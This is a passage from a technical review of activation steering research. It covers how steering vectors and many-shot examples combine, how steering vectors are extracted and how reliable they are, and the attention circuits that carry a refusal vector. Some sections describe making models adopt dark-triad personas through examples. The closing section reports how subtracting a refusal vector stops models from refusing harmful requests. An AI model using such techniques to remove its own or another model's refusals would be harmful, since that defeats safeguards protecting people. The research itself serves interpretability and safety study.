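They estimate $a$ from the model's behaviour because a CAA vector only approximates the true direction of the concept. Since $a\,m$ is the same for every prompt, they group it with $b$ and call the sum an altered prior. The ordinary logistic function turns the log odds into a probability. (An earlier equation in their paper has minus signs in front of these terms because it uses a version of the function that falls as its input rises.)

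The crossover point $N^*$ is where the log odds reach zero:

$$N^*=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $a\,m+b$ is already positive, the model favours the persona without any examples and there is nothing to cross.

The following numbers are invented. Let $b$ = −4, $a$ = $\gamma$ = 1 and $\alpha$ = 0.5. The log odds are then $-4+m+\sqrt{N}$, and the crossover is at $(4-m)^2$ examples. The table gives the log odds, with the probability of the persona's answer in brackets.

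| Examples | $m$ = 0 | $m$ = −1 | $m$ = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 (1.8%) | −5 (0.7%) | −7 (0.1%) |
| 16 | 0 (50%) | −1 (27%) | −3 (4.7%) |
| 25 | 1 (73%) | 0 (50%) | −2 (12%) |
| 49 | 3 (95%) | 2 (88%) | 0 (50%) |
| 100 | 6 (99.8%) | 5 (99.3%) | 3 (95%) |

Without steering, the model crosses over at 16 examples. Steering at −1 delays this to 25 examples, and steering at −3 delays it to 49. Each further unit of steering adds a longer delay than the one before, because later examples contribute less. But enough examples will outweigh steering of any fixed strength, because the vector's contribution stays at $a\,m$ while the contribution of the examples keeps growing.

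To keep the odds even at a given length, the strength would have to be

$$m=-\frac{b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}}{a}$$

In the invented case, the steering strength needed to bring the probability of the persona's answer down to 50% is −6 for 100 examples and −16 for 400. If the vector stopped working properly beyond −3, steering could not keep that probability below 50% in any prompt with more than 49 examples.

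It is less certain that real models behave this way in very long prompts. If the direction that examples build behaves more like an average than a sum, it might stop growing at some length, and a strong enough steering vector could then outweigh any number of examples. The experiment stopped at 128 examples, where the model already gave the persona's answer nearly every time, so it is hard to tell whether the curve levels off just below certainty or keeps rising.

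### How accurate the predictions are

Bigelow and colleagues fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ separately for each model and dataset. They used 29 of the 33 strengths, excluding ±5 and ±10, and 25 different numbers of examples, which gave 725 average probabilities per fit. To check the equation on new data, they left out two or three neighbouring strengths at a time, fitted the equation to the rest and predicted the missing values. The table gives the correlation between these predictions and the models' behaviour.

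| Test | Probability of the behaviour | Crossover point $N^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not reported |
| Flipped sentiment labels | 0.96 | not reported |
| Personas that models already favour | 0.87 | not reported |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama began to match a persona after only a few examples, but the equation fitted it as well as it fitted the smaller models. A larger model may therefore need fewer examples to outweigh the same amount of steering.

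The flipped-label task shows that the pattern isn't limited to personas. The model classified sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples permuted the three labels, so it had to learn a new meaning for each. The researchers made the steering vector from the difference between activations with permuted and normal labels. The model needed many more examples here than for the personas.

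The fit was weakest for personas that models already favour, such as an interest in science or music. For these, the probability sometimes rises more sharply with added examples or levels off sooner. Correlations also tend to be lower when most values are close to the maximum, so the correlation of 0.87 doesn't necessarily mean that the typical error was much larger.

The equation reproduces 725 averages with only four fitted numbers, which is good evidence that the two influences roughly add. If the vector had worked much better in short prompts than in moderately long ones, a single value of $a$ could not have fitted both. However, the test was easier than the correlations make it look. Most of the strengths between −1 and 1 are only 0.1 apart, so most of the missing values had fitted ones close by on both sides, and many smooth curves would have passed. Every number of examples also appeared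 in every fit, so the researchers never tested predictions for prompts longer than those used to fit the equation.

The ceiling on probability is another problem. Suppose a prompt with many examples has log odds of 6 and steering raises them to 9. The probability rises only from 99.8% to 99.99%, so the average would be almost the same if steering had no effect on that prompt. Only strongly negative steering can lower the probability enough to make a change in the vector's effect visible.

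A more direct test of additivity would add a fifth number, $\delta$, to the equation:

$$\text{log odds}=b+a\,m+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}+\delta\,m\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

$\delta$ would have the opposite sign to $a$ if examples weakened the vector, and the same sign if they strengthened it. Bigelow and colleagues don't report comparing the additive equation with one that includes an interaction, so their results show that the additive equation fits well but not that it fits better.

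### What happens at large strengths

In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of steering followed the expected S-shaped curve for strengths between −3 and 3 on the dark triad datasets, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. Beyond a threshold that differed between datasets, the probability of the persona's answer moved back towards 50%, even in prompts with very many examples.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) give a likely reason in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. A transformer rescales its activations to a standard size before each block and before the final unembedding. When $m$ is very large, the steering vector makes up nearly all of the activation, so rescaling shrinks the prompt's contribution to almost nothing. They prove that if the vector is added at every position, then in the limit the output no longer depends on the prompt.

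A model that ignored the prompt would score exactly the observed 50% on these questionnaires. It would give "Yes" the same probability on every question, whether 10% or 90%, and because "Yes" is the persona's answer to half of them, the persona's answer would get an average probability of 50%. The match is only suggestive, because the proof concerns unlimited steering strengths and Bigelow and colleagues stopped at 10. A fall from near 100% to 50% under heavy negative steering could look like partial success when the model has stopped responding to the question.

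The damage starts well before that point. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that any steering makes predictions of ordinary text worse, and that at small strengths the loss grows with the square of the strength. They found the same U-shaped curve in real models. If a developer raised $m$ to keep up with a lengthening prompt, each additional unit would therefore reduce quality more than the last.

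### Whether steering changes a prior

Under Bayes' rule, any constant added to the log odds is part of the prior. So for a choice between two options, "steering changes the prior" and "steering adds a constant" describe the same behaviour, and a good fit supports both equally. Calling this constant a prior is only informative if it leads to predictions that a plain sum does not.

The S-shaped response to steering isn't such a prediction, because Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a similar curve without involving beliefs about concepts. Their derivation covers vectors made from a difference of means and uses a simplified model with one free vector per context and a softmax at the end. When they steered real models towards 12 concepts and had another model judge the output, the curves were mostly S-shaped, with some exceptions where the steered model produced mainly punctuation.

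How models respond to examples doesn't settle the question either. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a scaling law from Bayes' rule and compared it with curves that have no Bayesian justification. Their tests on real models included three persona questionnaires from the same collection, along with reasoning questions and harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the typical error was 6.9% of the average probability for the Bayesian law, 6.7% for a logistic curve and 6.7–7.0% for two power laws. Across seven models, most differences between laws were not statistically significant. They conclude that their results are compatible with a Bayesian account but don't prove it.

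Their law also disagrees with the one that Bigelow and colleagues use. In the version Arora and colleagues fit, the evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, with no discount:

$$\log\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}+K\,n\,\log\frac{P^+}{P^-}$$

Here $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the priors of the demonstrated behaviour and its alternative, $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities that each gives to an example, $n$ is the number of examples, and $K$ is a fitted learning rate. The predicted probability can still level off below 100%, because $P^+$ can be less than 1. The two accounts both start from Bayes' rule but make different assumptions about how evidence accumulates. Because each fits its data well, a good fit is weak evidence for the details of either.

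Arora and colleagues have some evidence for a Bayesian reading. They trained small models on artificial data from five equally common sources, and their law recovered roughly equal priors. When they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the examples and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had the smallest error. They also found that instruction tuning lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B, but that enough examples brought the behaviour back. In the equation with steering, this training lowers $b$ just as a negative vector lowers $a\,m$, and adding examples overcomes both in the same way.

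The additive fit is evidence against one alternative, in which steering acts like a fixed number of extra examples. In the invented case, nine extra examples would add 3 to the log odds of an empty prompt but only 1 to a prompt that already had 16, because of the discount. A vector that worked this way would lose most of its effect as the prompt grew, but the additive fit uses a single value of $a$, which requires the effect to stay the same.

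The balanced questions also show that the vector does more than make one answer more likely. Its direct contribution to the logits is the same for every prompt, apart from rescaling, so that contribution can't raise "Yes" on one statement and "No" on another. Later layers must combine the steered activation with the content of the statement. Steering could do this by changing something like the model's estimate of which persona applies, but the result is equally consistent with the vector acting as an instruction to answer as that persona, similar to a function vector, without any such estimate.

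Other tests could separate these readings. A Bayesian learner's predictions should not change, on average, when it learns from data it generated itself. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests this by having a model continue a dataset with its own outputs many times and checking whether its predictions drift more than those of a known Bayesian model. *Belief or Circuitry?* proposes looking at where the prior comes from. It argues that if models need more examples to adopt a complicated hypothesis than a simple one, pattern-matching that ignores the structure of the hypotheses would be a poor explanation. Applying either test with and without a steering vector would show whether the vector acts as a change of prior should.

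### What the averages hide

Each of the 725 values in a fit is an average over 100 prompts. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their equation fits these averages better than the raw data, and compare this to findings in psychology that groups of people can approximate ideal reasoning even when individuals don't. The comparison may be apt, but an average can also look additive when the effects on individual prompts are far from a constant shift.

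Suppose every question starts with log odds of −1, a probability of 27%. Steering adds 3 to the log odds on half of the questions, raising the probability to 88%, and subtracts 1 on the other half, lowering it to 12%. The average probability is then 50%, the same as if steering had added 1 to the log odds on every question. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the vector works moderately well on every question, even though it lowers the probability on half of them.

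This is plausible, because Tan and colleagues found reversed effects on almost half of the inputs in some datasets from this collection. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) also starts from the observation that the same vector for the same concept can succeed on one input and fail on another. The equation may therefore be useful for estimating how a model will behave over many conversations, but much less useful for predicting whether steering will hold in a particular one.

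Steering typically had a clear effect in only one or a few layers. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model's belief may be localised in those layers, and leave open where the model computes the evidence. But they chose the layer because steering worked there, which makes an orderly response to $m$ more likely. The effective layer is also in the middle of the network, where examples have usually begun to influence the answer position, so the "prior" in the equation is not fixed before the model processes the examples.

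Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. The researchers offer three possible explanations: the model may represent belief in a non-linear way, CAA may have produced a poor vector, or the model may not represent the concept clearly enough for any vector to capture it. Setting $a$ to zero lets the equation describe such a model, but the theory does not predict which models will need this.

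The narcissism dataset is harder to reconcile with the belief interpretation. Small amounts of steering had less effect on it than on the other four, and Llama-3.1-8B also needed more examples to cross over. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that both results occur because the questions give a weaker signal of the persona. In their theory, however, signal strength affects only the evidence term, $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, and steering changes only the prior, so a weak signal should slow learning from examples without changing $a$. CAA builds its vector from the same kind of questions, so unclear questions may also produce a worse vector. That would reconcile the result with the theory, but it would attribute the weaker steering effect to how the researchers made the vector, not to how the model updates its beliefs.

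### Whether directions behave linearly

The constant $a$ depends on the linear representation hypothesis. If moving along a direction strengthens one concept in proportion to the distance, doubling $m$ should double the change in log odds. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed vectors that break this rule. He used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a model towards four tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. Each of four strengths produces a different task and none of the other three.

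He also found two vectors that each steer well for their own task, but whose sum steers for a third, unrelated task. This contradicts the idea that adding directions combines their concepts. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test that idea, since they steered along only one direction at a time, but they assume it in their derivation when they treat an activation as a sum of concept directions.

Hewitt rejects the objection that his vectors are unnatural. Critics could say that gradient descent searched for directions with exactly this odd behaviour, whereas CAA averages the activations a model produces on real text, and such averages might behave more regularly. Hewitt argues that averages of activations in spaces with thousands of dimensions are strange too, and that learned vectors steer better and damage quality less. He says anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural"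 precisely enough to exclude his examples, and he accepts that such a definition may exist.

The reply still has some force in this case. Hewitt shows that vectors with non-linear effects exist, but says himself that this doesn't rule out directions that behave linearly. Bigelow and colleagues measured the response to their CAA vectors at many strengths and found it close to linear in log odds, on average, over a limited range. The behavior of a specially trained vector doesn't invalidate those measurements. But Hewitt's result means that we can't expect the same from a new vector without testing it, or assume that a vector that works at one strength will do more of the same at a higher one.

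Even a vector with a linear effect may not represent the concept in its name. In the toy probe, with $w$ = (1, 0.5), the vectors (2, 1) and (2.5, 0) both add 2.5 to the log odds but point in different directions, so behaviour on one questionnaire can't distinguish them. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla examined the vectors themselves with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many candidate concepts. Across 950 concepts and four ways of making steering vectors for a small Gemma model, the matching concept was among a vector's top 20 components at most 0.4% of the time. This could be partly because the autoencoder hadn't learned the right concepts, but the result doesn't support the assumption that steering vectors are concept directions.

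Steering can also affect concepts other than its target. *Stories in Space* (2026) tracked how a model's estimates of several emotions changed as it read a story, and found that steering for sadness also changed its estimate of anger. This is evidence against the assumption that concept directions are nearly perpendicular, but not necessarily against the Bayesian interpretation. Sad characters in stories may often be angry too, in which case a sensible reader who expected more sadness would also expect more anger.

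Within a single conversation, Lampinen and colleagues observed a vector that helped in one context and backfired in another. The additive equation also can't describe this, because examples can outweigh the steering term $a\,m$ but can't change the sign of $a$.

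## Steering vectors extracted with and without examples

The additive equation describes how examples and steering change the log odds of an answer, but not whether they move the residual stream in the same direction. If they move it in different directions, a vector strong enough to restore the original answer would still not return the activation to its original value.

Researchers have mostly studied how examples affect steering vectors by adding examples to the extraction prompts and comparing the resulting vector with an ordinary CAA vector. The two vectors often point in clearly different directions but can steer about equally well on average.

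### Comparing directions

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction, whatever their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The toy steering vector $u$ = (2, 1) and a second vector $v$ = (1, 2) have a dot product of 4, and each has length $\sqrt5$. Their cosine similarity is therefore 4/5, or 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Doubling the length of either vector doesn't change the similarity. A similarity of −1 means the vectors point in opposite directions.

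Low values mean more in a large model than they would on paper. The residual stream of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat has 4,096 coordinates, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero. A similarity of 0.3 would be very unlikely by chance, even though it corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees. (Real activations are less evenly spread than random vectors, so some overlap is to be expected.)

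There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that examples act like a fixed vector. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Vectors*, show how examples change the output of an attention head at a token in the question. Let $h_q$ be the output without examples, $h_{ex}$ what the head collects from the examples, and $\alpha$ the share of attention that stays on the question. The new output is $\alpha h_q+(1-\alpha)h_{ex}$, so the examples shift it by

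$$(1-\alpha)(h_{ex}-h_q)$$

Liu and colleagues compare this to adding a vector, but the shift depends on $h_q$, which differs between questions. If $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $h_{ex}$ = (3, 1), an $h_q$ of (−1, 1) is shifted by (2, 0), while an $h_q$ of (3, −3) is shifted by (0, 2). These shifts are perpendicular, even though the examples are the same. In a real model, $\alpha$ and $h_{ex}$ also vary with the question. A steering vector is the same for every question, so at best it matches an average of these shifts.

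One way to check for a match is to project the activations onto the steering vector, which measures how far they lie along it, and see whether the projection grows as the prompt gains examples. Even if the projection correlates with behaviour, the behaviour could depend on movement in other directions. Suppose that the steering vector is (2, 1) and examples move an activation by (4, −3). The projection grows by 2.24, the same amount as from adding the steering vector once, but the whole movement has a length of 5 and is mostly perpendicular to the vector. To test whether the behaviour depends on the movement along the vector, one would have to remove that movement from the activations for prompts with examples and see whether the behaviour disappears.

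### Seven ways to write the extraction prompt

Braun and colleagues built their seven kinds of prompt from three optional parts: an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five examples that show or avoid it, and an answer appended to the question. The eighth combination, with none of these parts, would make the two prompts in each pair identical. The researchers recorded the activation at the answer's position when the prompt included an answer, and otherwise at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers.

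They did this for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 Chat. Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports the experiments at greater length. It uses the same model and datasets, so it adds detail but isn't an independent replication.

| Vectors compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| All seven prompt types | 0.07–0.86 |
| The three types without an appended answer | 0.32–0.44 |
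| The four types with an appended answer | 0.25–0.86 |
| Appended answer plus an instruction, examples or both | 0.61–0.86 |

The lowest similarities must come from comparing a vector recorded before the answer with one recorded after it, because similarities within each group never fall below 0.25. Braun's explanation is that choosing an answer takes different computations from choosing the token that follows it.

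Within the group with an appended answer, the value of 0.25 must involve the plain prompt, which has no instruction or examples. Adding at least one of these therefore changes the vector's direction a lot. But the vectors from prompts with an instruction and prompts with examples are fairly similar, so much of this change probably isn't specific to examples. Both additions come before the question and indicate how the model should behave.

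Sampling error is too small to explain the differences. Vectors recomputed from 200 or more prompts of the same type had similarities above 0.99, and the main comparison used 250.

The vectors pointed in different directions but had similar average effects. Every type raised the average log odds of the target behaviour, and none was clearly best. For each type, the log odds fell on between 29% and 43% of the test questions. On the six behaviours easiest to steer, the average gain in log odds was between 2.12 and 3.15, and the log odds fell on 9.5–22.5% of questions. On the six hardest, they fell on about half of the questions, and some types lowered the average.

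Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type of vector were usually easy to steer with the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. On individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed. The vector from five examples alone, with no instruction or appended answer, was even negatively correlated with many of the others. It tended to help most on the questions where they helped least, so it can't simply be a noisier version of the same vector. These differences between questions matter more for control than the averages do, because a developer who switches extraction prompts may see the same average score while steering fails on different questions.

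The comparison isn't entirely even. The test questions had the plain format, which Braun acknowledges may favour vectors extracted from plain prompts. The researchers also added each vector at a strength of 1 without rescaling it, so longer vectors changed the model's activations more.

### Directional agreement and failures on individual inputs

Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that a steering vector can fail or reverse on individual inputs. As Braun recounts, they traced part of the problem to models' preferences for particular answers, such as "A" over "B". They also found that behaviours hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in another, which suggests that the cause lies largely in the behaviour or its dataset.

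Braun and colleagues looked for the cause in the activation differences between paired prompts, which CAA averages into the steering vector. They calculated the cosine similarity between each difference and the vector, and used the average to measure directional agreement. For example, if a dataset's differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), the steering vector is (3, 0) and the agreement is 0.95. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the steering vector is (1, 0) and the agreement is 0.32, although the differences are just as long.

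Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement predicted larger steering effects and fewer reversals. The thesis also reports the average length of the differences divided by the length of the vector, which was about 2 for the easiest behaviours and above 4 for the hardest. When all the differences have the same length, this ratio is one divided by the agreement. The lengths within each dataset didn't vary much, so these ratios imply agreement of roughly 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and below 0.25 for the hardest.

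Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when a model doesn't represent the behaviour as one coherent direction. In that case, no fixed vector could work for every input. But low agreement can also have a harmless cause. In the second toy dataset, the first coordinate might represent the behaviour and the second the choice between "A" and "B". If each letter matches the behaviour half of the time, averaging cancels the second coordinate, which is its purpose in CAA. The resulting vector points in exactly the right direction but is short.

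Length could therefore explain part of the correlation between agreement and effect size, since a short vector has less effect at a strength of 1. It explains the reversals less well, because as long as a model responds roughly linearly, changing a vector's length changes the size of its effect but not its sign. This makes the link between low agreement and reversals better evidence for the researchers' conclusion.

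The activation differences from prompts with instructions and examples agreed much more closely, but steering was no more reliable. With an instruction and no appended answer, ten pairs of prompts were enough in most datasets to produce a vector with a similarity above 0.95 to the one from the full data. The agreement was probably higher because the same encouraging or discouraging text preceded every question and so contributed the same difference to every pair, which doesn't make the vector any more suitable for a particular question. Agreement may be useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format, but it's a poor guide to which format to use.

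Behaviours were also easier to steer when activations with and without the behaviour were better separated along the steering vector. The discriminability index, $d'$, measures this separation as the gap between the two group means divided by the typical spread within a group. With means at −1 and 1, a spread of 0.5 gives a $d'$ of 4, while a spread of 2 gives a $d'$ of 1, where the groups overlap heavily.

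Braun also trained logistic-regression probes, which separated the groups with little overlap even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This does not show that the model represents these behaviours clearly in some other direction, because each probe was trained on 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions each, and Braun measured the separation on those same activations. A linear classifier can almost always separate two groups when there are fewer points than dimensions, even if the labels are random.

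In the thesis, Braun avoids claiming that agreement or separation causes steering to work. Both might follow from a common cause, such as a behaviour that the model represents linearly. Testing this would require changing the representation, which Braun considers currently infeasible.

### Vectors from many-shot prompts

Braun and colleagues used either five examples or none. In an appendix, Bigelow and colleagues extracted vectors for the psychopathy persona from Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples before the question. The first example made the vector much longer and turned it sharply away from the vector extracted without examples. Further examples gradually lengthened the vector in most layers and turned it towards the one extracted with 128 examples.

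When all the vectors were rescaled to the same length, the few-shot ones steered the model less than the zero-shot one, although their effect grew slightly with the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues do not explain this.

The examples might dilute the vector, leaving its useful part intact but adding something irrelevant, such as information about the prompt's format. In a three-coordinate version of the toy model, suppose the zero-shot vector is (2, 1, 0), the few-shot vector is (2, 1, 4) and the probe's weights are (1, 0.5, 0). Both vectors add 2.5 to the log odds, but the few-shot vector is about twice as long, and their similarity is only 0.49. Rescaling the few-shot vector to the zero-shot vector's length reduces its effect to 1.2. If this is what happened, the few-shot vector should work about as well as the zero-shot one at its original length. Dilution would also explain why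 the examples did no obvious harm in Braun and colleagues' experiment, which didn't equalise the lengths.

The vector's effect might instead depend on the context it was extracted from. Later layers may respond properly to a few-shot vector only when the prompt also contains examples. If so, the few-shot vector should work as well as the zero-shot vector on longer prompts.

Examples may also change what the answer token represents. After several psychopathic answers, a harmless one breaks the pattern, while another psychopathic one continues it. The activation difference could then partly represent whether the answer matches the examples, which would mean little in a prompt that has none. One test would be to extract a vector from examples of an arbitrary rule, such as alternating between "Yes" and "No", and check whether it resembles the few-shot persona vector.

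Finally, the best layer may have moved, so a vector extracted with examples might work better at a different one.

### Function vectors and in-context vectors

An earlier comparison of function vectors with Liu and colleagues' in-context vectors gives some support to the idea that vectors depend on the context they came from. Both kinds of vector were meant to replace the examples in a prompt. In-context vectors are closer to CAA because the examples never appear together in one prompt. The model processes the two halves of each example, such as an offensive sentence and its polite rewrite, separately. The method subtracts the activations at the last token of each half and takes the main direction of these differences as the vector. It adds this vector at every layer and token, then restores each activation to its original length.

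*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon et al., 2024) compares function vectors with in-context vectors, mainly on Llama 2 Chat. Function vectors were better at precise tasks. On capitalising words, the model's accuracy was 28.8% without steering, 66.5% with an in-context vector and 97.1% with a function vector.

The order reversed for changes of tone. In one test, where the model had to continue negative reviews in a positive tone, an in-context vector raised the success rate from 24% to 87%, while a function vector lowered it to 15%. The in-context vector also made the text much more repetitive. A different extraction format gave more fluent text but somewhat weaker steering. The researchers tuned the strength and the number of examples only for the in-context vectors, which gave that method an advantage.

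Brumley and colleagues suggest that behaviours such as tone don't depend on just a few attention heads. The 20 most influential heads had much less effect on tasks involving such behaviours than on tasks like naming capital cities. A persona learned from examples may also be spread across many heads, so the task directions found for verbs and capitals may not describe it well.

The format of the extraction prompts also had a large effect on accuracy. When the researchers extracted the capitalisation vector from bare pairs of words, accuracy was 25.9%, no better than without steering. Writing the pairs as questions and answers, like the test prompts, raised it to 66.5%. They concluded that in-context vectors overfit to the style of the examples they are built from, although the question-and-answer format also introduced new negative examples, which may explain part of the improvement. The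 few-shot vectors in Bigelow and colleagues' appendix could have the same weakness.

### Recording before or after the answer

The choice of extraction text had a larger effect in *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026). The researchers steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters towards 20 targets, including mentioning coffee, using many emojis, refusing requests and giving nonsensical answers. A steered response counted as a success only if another language model judged that it showed the target and was still readable. For every source of activations, the researchers searched over layers and strengths and kept the best result, so differences in vector length should matter little.

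The table gives the average success rate for each kind of extraction text. The columns show whether the activation came from the last token or was an average over the whole text.

| Text used for extraction | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Text that already showed the behaviour often produced poor steering vectors. The best vectors on average came from the end of the question, just before the model answers, although for Qwen averaging over the whole exchange did slightly better. Ye and colleagues argue that useful activations represent what the model is about to do, while activations recorded afterwards mostly represent what it has already written. The usual CAA recipe also records activations after the answer, but its answers are single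 letters or words rather than whole responses.

They then tested this with texts that stop just before the behaviour appears. For the target "dog", one text ended with "Mornings feel easier when I see my". Some texts began with an instruction, some with three completed examples and some with both. The texts with both gave the best vectors in all three models, so examples don't always make a vector worse.

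Activations recorded at this point still contain a lot of information unrelated to the target, such as the chat format and the question. Ye and colleagues removed some of it by subtracting the activation recorded on a matching text without the instruction or examples. This produced better vectors than ordinary contrastive methods, which fits the dilution explanation for Bigelow and colleagues' result.

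Timing might also explain why examples helped in one experiment and hurt in the other, since Ye and colleagues recorded activations before the behaviour appeared and Bigelow and colleagues recorded them after the answer. However, Braun and colleagues tried both positions, with and without examples, and found no clearly best combination. But their test was quite different, because they scored a single answer token using one layer and one strength, while Ye and colleagues scored written responses at the best settings they could find. According to Ye and colleagues, *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) also reports different findings about which source texts work best, but it covered only a small set of personality traits.

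The 2026 results also weaken Braun's conclusion that unreliability comes mainly from how a model represents a behaviour and not from the extraction prompt. Changing only the source of the activations roughly doubled the success rate, so a failure with one extraction method doesn't show that a behaviour can't be steered. But success rates at the best settings don't measure how often a vector steers individual inputs the wrong way, the problem Tan and colleagues identified. Settling both disagreements would take an experiment that varies the number of examples and the recording position together, equalises the vectors' lengths, and reports reversals on each input for both single-token answers and longer responses.

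## How attention carries a refusal steering vector

Braun and colleagues found that steering vectors pointing in clearly different directions can work about equally well on average. This may be because the vectors all act through the same attention heads and feed-forward blocks. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) tested this for refusal by tracing a vector's effect through the model, starting at the layer where they added it and ending at the words the model wrote.

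The experiments used instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 families, with 2, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The basic steering vector was the mean activation on 128 harmful requests minus the mean on 128 harmless ones. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes refusals less likely. Steering covered every token position, including those in the prompt, which affects how far the results extend to other methods.

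### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether part of a model causes a behaviour. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's output from the first run into the second, and lets the later layers recompute. Suppose the researcher asks for the capital of France in the first run and the capital of Italy in the second. If copying one attention head's output moves the second answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that head carries information about which country the question is about.

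The researcher can also copy a single connection, or edge, from one component to a later one. Cheng and colleagues gave the steered and unsteered runs the same text, so the runs differed only in the steering vector. They measured the logit of the steered model's preferred token minus the logit of the unsteered model's preferred token. If this difference is −2 in the unsteered run, and copying one edge from the steered run raises it to −0.5, the edge has an indirect effect of 1.5.

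The Llama model has 124,441 edges from the steering layer onwards, too many to test one at a time. Cheng and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{IE}(u,v)\approx\left(u_{\text{steered}}-u_{\text{base}}\right)^{\top}\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\partial \Delta(h+s_i d)}{\partial v}$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit difference, $h$ the unsteered activation, $d$ the steering vector, and $s_1$ to $s_{10}$ are ten strengths between zero and full steering. The first factor is how much steering changes the output of $u$. The second is how strongly the logit difference responds to the input of $v$. Averaging over ten strengths makes the estimate more accurate when that response is curved.

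Most patching studies examine a single answer token, but a refusal takes a sentence or more. Cheng and colleagues therefore generated whole responses and kept those where steering had switched the model between refusing and complying. They fed each response back to the steered and unsteered models one token at a time, so that both always had the same preceding text. Positions where the two models predict different tokens count towards the estimate. For example, at the start of a reply to a request for a cake recipe, the steered model might predict "I" and the unsteered model "Sure". After "I cannot", both might predict "help", so the method skips that position because there is no steering effect to explain. Each edge's score is its average over the remaining positions in all the responses. The researchers repeated this with responses from the unsteered model to measure movement away from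 the steered behaviour.

The highest-scoring edges that connect the steering layer to the output form a circuit. To test it, Cheng and colleagues steered the model while holding every edge outside the circuit at its unsteered value. For example, if the logit difference is −2 without steering, 4 with steering and 3.1 with only the circuit active, the circuit restores 5.1 of the 6 units, or 85%. They considered a circuit faithful if it restored at least 85%, and 8–11% of the edges were enough to do so in each model. The edges outside the circuit alone restored almost nothing.

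### Different vectors, the same circuit

For Gemma and Llama, the researchers also trained two vectors by gradient descent. One made responses with the desired behaviour more likely, and the other made the model prefer those responses to ones with the opposite behaviour. The cosine similarities between the three kinds of vector were only 0.10–0.42, yet any two of their circuits shared about 90% or more of the smaller one's edges.

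Circuits can share edges and still work differently, so Cheng and colleagues steered with each vector through the circuits they had found for the others. This preserved most of the steering effect, whereas random circuits of twice the size restored less than 10% of it.

This suggests that quite different vectors can act through the same components, at least for refusal. However, the three vectors were not fully independent, because some of the responses used to train the second and third came from a model steered with the first. The researchers also added all three at the same layer, and vectors made for another layer might act through other edges.

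Cheng and colleagues also set to zero the coordinates of each vector with the least influence on the logit difference. The vectors kept most of their effect with about 85% of their coordinates removed in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. Removing coordinates at random preserved the effect only up to about 40% in Gemma. The remaining coordinates overlapped between the three kinds of vector more than expected by chance, so some of the disagreement in direction probably comes from coordinates that have little effect.

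Steering Gemma with a sparser vector impaired its prediction of general text more than steering with the full vector. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 12.8 to 17.6 when the researchers used the full vector, and to 20.1 when they removed 84% of its coordinates.

### Freezing the attention weights

Cheng and colleagues tested whether steering depends more on the routing (QK) or the content (OV) of attention heads by freezing each in turn. To freeze the routing, they first ran the model without steering for each new token and stored its attention weights. They then ran it on the same text with steering, replaced the attention weights in every layer with the stored ones, and generated the next token. The vector could still change what the heads copied, but not which tokens they attended to. To freeze the content, they followed the same steps but stored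 and replaced the values instead of the attention weights.

They scored steering in both directions, by how often it made the model refuse harmless requests and how often it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones. The table shows the drop in success, in percentage points, across the six combinations of model and direction.

| Part of the vector's effect removed | Average drop | Range |
|---|---|---|
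| Changes to attention weights | 8.8 | 3–15 |
| All changes to attention values | 64.0 | 47–96 |
| Direct changes to attention values only | 47.0 | 17–86 |
| Direct changes to feed-forward inputs | 45.2 | 23–76 |

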